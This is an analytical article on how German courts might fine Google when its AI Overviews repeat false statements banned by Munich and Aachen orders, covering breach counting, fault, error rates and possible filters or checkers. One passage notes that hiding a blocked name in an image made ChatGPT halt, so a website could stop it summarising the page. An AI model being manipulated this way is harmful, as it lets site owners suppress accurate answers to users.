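The Munich and Aachen orders prohibit certain false statements outright, but a court can fine Google for repeating one only if Google was at fault. This requirement rarely matters to a newspaper, which can permanently delete a false sentence. Google's system writes a new answer each time, so a false statement can reappear in different words after Google has tried to remove it. No German court appears to have decided whether to fine a company for this. The Munich parties have settled, so such a decision is now more likely to come from Aachen.

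### How a claimant enforces an order

Because nobody can physically force a company to refrain from a statement, German law relies on deterrence, as the law professor Riehm (2021) explains in *Vorlesung ZPO II*. The court threatens a penalty in advance and imposes it after a breach, but it does not monitor compliance itself. So the Aachen doctor would have to discover any repeat of the statement, prove it and apply for a fine.

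The fine can be as low as 5 euros. In LG München I's *Ordnungsgeld wegen Zuwiderhandlung gegen Unterlassungsurteil* (2025), the chamber that later decided the AI Overview case fined a defendant 1,500 euros for breaching an order to stop making a statement about who owned a villa. The defendant had left an article with the statement online for four months after receiving the order, and it was still there on the day of the decision. The judges kept the fine low because this was a first breach, and warned that another would cost considerably more. An order to stop can thus require action, such as taking down an existing article.

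Courts must also consider the defendant's finances, so that a fine hurts rich and poor offenders equally. Even the maximum fine of 250,000 euros is trivial for Google, so the penalty's effect depends largely on how many breaches a court counts.

The BGH's *Ordnungsmittelverfahren wegen Verstoßes gegen einen Unterlassungstitel* (2020) concerned a company that arranged places to study medicine abroad and kept using prohibited advertising claims in its emails. Two emails sent 19 seconds apart counted as one breach, whether an employee or a program had sent them. An email from eleven weeks earlier counted separately, because the company had received an application for a fine in between and had to decide again whether to continue. The earlier email counted twice, because it broke two of the judgment's numbered prohibitions.

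On this approach, hundreds of false AI answers in one afternoon might be a single breach, but any that appeared after an application for a fine would count as a new breach. The Munich order lists eight statements about the parent company and seven about the subsidiary, so one overview that repeated them all might amount to fifteen breaches. The BGH also took small changes of wording as a sign that the company had decided again to break the order, but that inference does not hold for a system that rewords everything automatically.

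Claimants also have to act quickly, because a court normally has two years from the breach to impose a fine, and applying for one does not extend that deadline. In the email case, the BGH found one more breach than the lower court had, but could not increase the fines because the two years had passed.

An Amsterdam judge set a simpler kind of penalty in March 2026, according to PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non-consensual nude images* (2026). Each of the three companies behind Grok must pay 100,000 euros for every day it fails to comply, up to 10 million euros. Nobody has to count individual pictures, but the penalty for a day could be the same whether Grok generates one prohibited picture or thousands.

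### Statements that are the same in substance

German courts apply an order to stop to any statement that keeps the core of the prohibited one, because otherwise a defendant could escape the order by changing a single word. The company with the emails had altered its sentences slightly, and the BGH accepted the lower court's finding that they were still misleading in the same way.

The order from LG München I suits a system that rewords its answers. It lists the accusations in summary form, attaches the two overviews as examples and names no search term. If an AI Overview again falsely claimed that the publishers trick people into subscriptions, Google would be in breach whatever the wording and whatever the user had typed. The order less clearly covers the same claim in AI Mode, because it refers to AI Overviews and Google could argue that the court never examined AI Mode.

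The rule has limits, because the fine resembles a criminal penalty and a defendant has to be able to tell what is forbidden. Suppose a court has prohibited the false statement that Max Mustermann, the finance director in the invented example, received a suspended sentence for taking bribes. Later answers might or might not breach that order.

| Later answer | Would the order cover it? |
|---|---|
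| Mustermann got eleven months on probation in a corruption trial. | Almost certainly, because only the wording is different |
| Mustermann lost his job over a bribery affair. | Uncertain, because the bribery remains but the conviction is gone |
| A manager of the utility got a suspended sentence in June. Mustermann was its head of finance until March. | Uncertain, because both sentences are true and readers may or may not connect them |
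| Mustermann is not the manager who took bribes. | No, although it puts his name next to the crime |

A filter for the words "suspended sentence" would miss the first two answers, and a filter for Mustermann's name together with "bribes" would block the last, which is true. To comply, Google has to recognise what an answer means before the user sees it.

### What counts as fault

The doctor did not have to show fault to obtain the order, but a fine would require fault. The Federal Constitutional Court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, BVerfG) derives this requirement from the constitution. Because the fine punishes past wrongdoing, the person fined must be individually to blame.

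The BVerfG's *Nichtannahmebeschluss* (2024) dealt with a rapper whom a court had forbidden to spread three lines of a song, word for word or in substance. At two concerts he sang one line and held the microphone out to the audience, who sang the others. He also posted a video of one concert. The regional court in Munich fined him 65,000 euros, in the fifth set of proceedings over the same song. It pointed out that he could have rapped different words or played a sound over the forbidden lines.

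The higher court in Munich upheld the fine and held that a person under an order can be at fault for not taking reasonable steps to influence other people. The rapper had even encouraged them. The Federal Constitutional Court (BVerfG) refused to hear his complaint because he had not argued it properly, so it did not fully review that reasoning.

Google has more control over its model than a rapper has over a crowd, but it is less able to predict the result. No employee chooses the wording of an answer, so a court would have to ask whether the people in charge had taken adequate precautions. Google would clearly be negligent if it did nothing after receiving the order. Blocking only the exact sentence would probably be negligent too, because Google itself told the Munich judges that the overviews vary. If Google had tested its correction with many different queries and kept monitoring the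 answers, a rare repeat might be nobody's fault. That defence would be weaker the second time, since the BGH allows higher fines when earlier measures have evidently not been enough.

### One repeat in a thousand answers

Suppose Google's correction leaves the false claim in only 0.1% of answers about the doctor. If the answers are independent, the chance that 1,000 in a row are all free of the claim is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that the claim appears at least once is therefore about 63%.

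If Google's system still repeated the false claim in one answer in 1,000 after a correction, someone who checked 100 answers would find nothing wrong about 90% of the time. They would need roughly 3,000 answers in a row without the claim to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in 1,000. To keep the chance of any repeat in 1,000 queries under 5%, Google would have to reduce the rate to about one answer in 19,500.

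Independence means that each answer has the same chance of containing the claim, whatever the other answers contain, which is unlikely to be true of real answers. If Google stored each answer and showed it to 100 people, 1,000 searches would need only ten new answers. The chance of a repeat would fall to about 1%, but 100 people would read the accusation if it happened.

The rate could also depend on the query. Perhaps only ten of the 1,000 searches include the word "Freistellung", and the claim has a 10% chance of returning in each of those and none in the rest. The average rate is still 0.1% and the chance of at least one repeat is still about 65%, but anyone who knows the word can find the accusation within a few attempts. In Aachen, different search terms had already produced similar texts.

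A court would probably treat even one repeat as a breach, because the order does not allow for a small error rate. The 999 correct answers would matter for fault and the size of the fine. Google's stated aim of getting the vast majority of AI Overviews right is reasonable for a product, but Google could achieve it and still breach an order about one person.

The doctor might never notice a rare repeat. Löffel Abrar advises people to call up a false answer several times to show that it can be reproduced, but if the answer appears in 0.1% of searches, the doctor would need 693 searches for an even chance of seeing it once. The 63% therefore overstates Google's legal risk, although a patient or future employer may still come across the accusation.

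### What Google could change

Google does not appear to have announced any product change in response to either order. In the Munich case, it pointed to a revision made by machine learning but did not say whether anyone had deliberately corrected the text.

A warning that AI can make mistakes is the easiest response but would do the least to comply with the order, because the prohibited statement would still appear. A note that the doctor is not the man in the criminal case would help readers more, but it would appear in searches by people who had never heard of the case and permanently link his name to it. The later Munich overview, which warned against confusing the publishers with another company, had a similar drawback.

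Filtering a name is more reliable but can have strange side effects. In late 2024 users found that ChatGPT broke off with an error message whenever it was about to write "David Mayer". The same happened with several other names, including Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, and Jonathan Turley, an American law professor. ChatGPT had earlier produced false accusations against both. It had described Hood as convicted for his part in a bribery scandal that he had helped to expose. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged Mayer's name by mistake, and it unblocked the name.

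The filter affected everybody who shared a blocked name, and ChatGPT could not finish even a harmless text that contained one. One user showed that hiding the name in a picture made the chatbot stop, so a website could have used the same trick to keep ChatGPT from summarising it. A filter in Google Search would have the same weaknesses, and it would also miss an answer that identified the doctor by his former post.

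Google could instead show no AI answer when somebody searches for the doctor. This would do little harm in AI Overviews, because most searches do not produce one anyway and the ordinary links would remain. AI Mode has no ordinary links beneath its answers, so it would have to refuse openly, and users might wonder what Google was hiding. The doctor would also lose accurate answers about his research or his new practice. Declining only questions about his departure and any criminal proceedings seems the best compromise if Google cannot correct the answer itself.

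Comparing each answer with its sources would preserve more information, but the checker will make mistakes too. Suppose one in 1,000 answers about people contains a mix-up, and a checker catches 95% of these but also rejects 2% of the correct answers. Out of 100,000 answers, it would stop 95 of the 100 false ones and 1,998 correct ones, or about 21 correct answers for each false one. The five false answers it missed would be about one in 19,600 of those still shown, which is roughly the rate needed to keep the risk of a repeat in 1,000 queries at 5%.

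These figures are invented, and the result could be worse if the checker resembles the model that wrote the answer. A checker that accepts a mix-up once may accept it every time. The Aachen judges' suggestion that Google confront its own AI with the doctor's objections has the same problem. However, neither order requires Google to check answers about everyone. If Google checks only answers about people who have complained, any answers it wrongly rejects will be about those people, who would probably rather have no answer than a false one.

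Google would also have to check whom each source is about, because otherwise a true sentence about someone else would pass. Matching names would not be enough, because a company may trade under several, as the Munich publishers do, and a strict check would reject an accurate article that used an unfamiliar one. It would also reject every court report that omits the defendant's name, even when the person in the query was the defendant. That loss is easier to accept, because the newspaper usually had a reason for withholding the name, and an AI that guessed it correctly would reveal it anyway.

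In Search Engine Journal, Forrester expects platforms to rely on fewer, more trusted sources, to give more weight to facts that several independent sources share, and to hedge or decline when they cannot tell whom a query means. He labels this as his opinion. Hedging or declining would directly address the Aachen error, but favoring shared facts would not, since many newspapers can agree about the other man's conviction. He also predicts that these changes will spread beyond Germany because separate systems for each country are expensive. That is plausible for a new way of selecting sources, but less so for blocking one name in one country, which is much cheaper. Search engines already remove links country by country.

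### The accurate answers that might disappear

The strongest practical objection to the orders is that Google will remove too much. It earns almost nothing from any single answer about a small company, but a mistake can bring a lawsuit. People who would have benefited from an accurate warning about a dishonest shop will not sue Google for leaving it out. A cautious company would therefore stop answering such questions, and dishonest businesses would have a reason to complain about accurate answers. Forrester thinks platforms may stop writing about private individuals and smaller firms, although he lists this as a development that would prove his main forecast wrong.

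The Munich judges replied that a person harmed by an invented connection has nobody else to sue. This justifies a claim against Google, but it does not answer the objection, because a necessary remedy can still have bad side effects. Those side effects are tolerable because the source articles stay online and in the search results when Google removes an AI answer, whereas hardly anybody will find an article after Google removes the link to it. A customer who searches for a dishonest shop can still read the law firm's warning, but loses the convenience of the AI answer and might not scroll down far enough to find the warning.

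The fault requirement also reduces the pressure on Google to remove everything. A company that investigates complaints properly and tests its corrections has a good defence against a fine, even if the system occasionally fails. It would still have to pay lawyers to argue this, and until a court has defined reasonable precautions, showing no answer will often be cheaper.

The objection is stronger when the accusation appears on a web page. The person concerned can then sue the author, and readers have an interest in a summary of what customers or journalists have reported. The Munich court nevertheless prohibited some statements that had a basis in customer reviews. If other courts do the same, Google may avoid mentioning complaints about small businesses, even justified ones. It would have much less reason to do so if orders covered only connections that no source makes.
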